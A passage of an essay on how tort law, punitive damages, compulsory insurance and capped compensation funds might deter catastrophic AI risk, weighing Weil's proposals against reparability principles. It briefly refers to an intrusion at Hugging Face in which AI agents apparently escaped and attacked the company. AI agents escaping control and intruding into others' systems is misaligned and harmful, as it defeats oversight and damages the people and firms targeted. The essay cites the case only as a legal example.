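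The directive compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it. Claims also still require a defect, whereas liability for blasting applies even if the dynamite was not defective. A producer can generally avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time the product went on sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that favours developers of poorly understood systems.

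### Charging for catastrophes before they happen

Strict liability deters only as far as a company can pay. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and courts value each death at $10 million. An accident that killed 10,000 people would use up all its assets, and any further deaths would cost it nothing. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this is the central weakness of current American law, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil calls such risks *uninsurable*.

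His remedy is *punitive damages*, which courts add to ordinary compensation to punish or deter. He would apply them to smaller accidents related to the uninsurable risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

Take a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a death, the expected loss is

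1/100,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $100 million.

Suppose the same weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss that does $5 million of damage. For the developer to expect to pay $100 million, the punitive damages after a near miss would have to be

$100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion.

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be a good candidate for such an award if whatever allowed the agents to escape could also contribute to a much larger disaster. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, and Harvard College (2026) reports that the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers before anything went wrong.

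The size of the award is the obvious legal obstacle. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards will be constitutional if their ratio to compensation exceeds single digits, and the ratio in the example is 2,000 to 1. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan would need new legislation or a major change in the case law.

Companies might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer might stop its agents from attacking well-known companies without changing the agents' underlying behaviour. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this and replies that the formula must give heavy weight to how far preventing a particular near miss also reduces the uninsurable risk. This adjustment is right in principle, but a court would have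 to measure the relationship between an actual accident and a catastrophe that has never happened.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees. He thinks the core problem is that developers don't bear the costs they impose on others, and liability makes them do so. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he still concedes important gaps, saying that liability cannot hold a company responsible when its release pushes rivals to move faster with less caution, or deal well with a catastrophe that is unlikely to give any warning.

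Weil's proposal only partly fits the right against imposed risk. It charges a developer for endangering people who have suffered no harm, which ordinary tort law almost never does, but the money goes to the victim of the near miss. In the example, a company that suffered $5 million in damage would collect $10 billion. That figure is based on the possible deaths of a million people, who would get nothing. McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule would have paid each of them for the risk. Weil's proposal is better understood as a deterrent, and it would deter just as well if the state took the money.

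### What money cannot repair

Ordinary tort law usually awards no damages for a risk that never causes harm. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway had exposed a pipefitter to asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. Because he had no symptoms, the US Supreme Court refused him both damages for his fear of cancer and a lump sum for future medical checks. Some state courts award the cost of medical monitoring, and judges can sometimes order a person to stop a threatening activity. But the sleeper in Smith's example would have no negligence claim if the chamber turned out to be empty. Even if he had a right that the shooter not pull the trigger, tort law would not make the shooter pay for infringing it.

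The law sometimes caps liability for very large accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private nuclear power, requires operators to insure each reactor site, currently for $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American power reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that total, and Congress decides what else to do. For the most serious accidents, operators give up many of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove fault.

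People who lived near planned reactors challenged the limit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. The Court noted that the law provided a substantial fund and that Congress had committed itself to act if the fund ran out. A shared fund is better for victims than a single bankrupt company, and it gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave. But the cap leaves the public with the worst part of the risk. $16 billion would cover 1,600 deaths at $10 million each, or provide $2 for every person alive.

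A similar fund for AI could pay for many serious accidents. It would not satisfy Yunmeng Cai, a contractualist whom Endörfer discusses. Cai thinks people may impose a risk only if they guarantee compensation that reasonably reduces the victims' harm. No fund can guarantee compensation for extinction, since nobody would be left to claim it. Weil's formula also has difficulty with extinction, because the damages become so large. At a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is $80 billion, and a near miss that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening would call for punitive damages of $8 trillion.

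If strict liability makes a dangerous activity acceptable by requiring that any damage be repaired, it cannot do so when the damage is irreparable. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) uses this idea to limit the risks people may impose. In one version, it is wrong to risk permanently destroying a whole kind of thing, because that harm is irreparable in principle. In the other, it is wrong to risk a harm that could be repaired in principle but is too large for anyone to realistically repair.

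The first version does not forbid driving, at least on a natural reading, because humanity survives a road death even though the loss of that person is permanent. The second version might forbid an industrial plant that could contaminate more land than a country could ever clean up. Hayenhjelm stresses that people usually decide about risks with poor knowledge of the probabilities and of the moral principles that apply. Her test has an advantage in those conditions, because a developer can know that extinction would be irreparable without a reliable estimate of its probability.

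The main objection arises from that same advantage. If even the most remote chance of an irreparable disaster counted, Hayenhjelm's principle would bring back the problem of paralysis. It might also forbid a risky technology that was the best protection against a greater irreparable loss. Her principle therefore needs a way to decide which dangers are credible enough to count, and a way to compare them when every choice involves such a danger.
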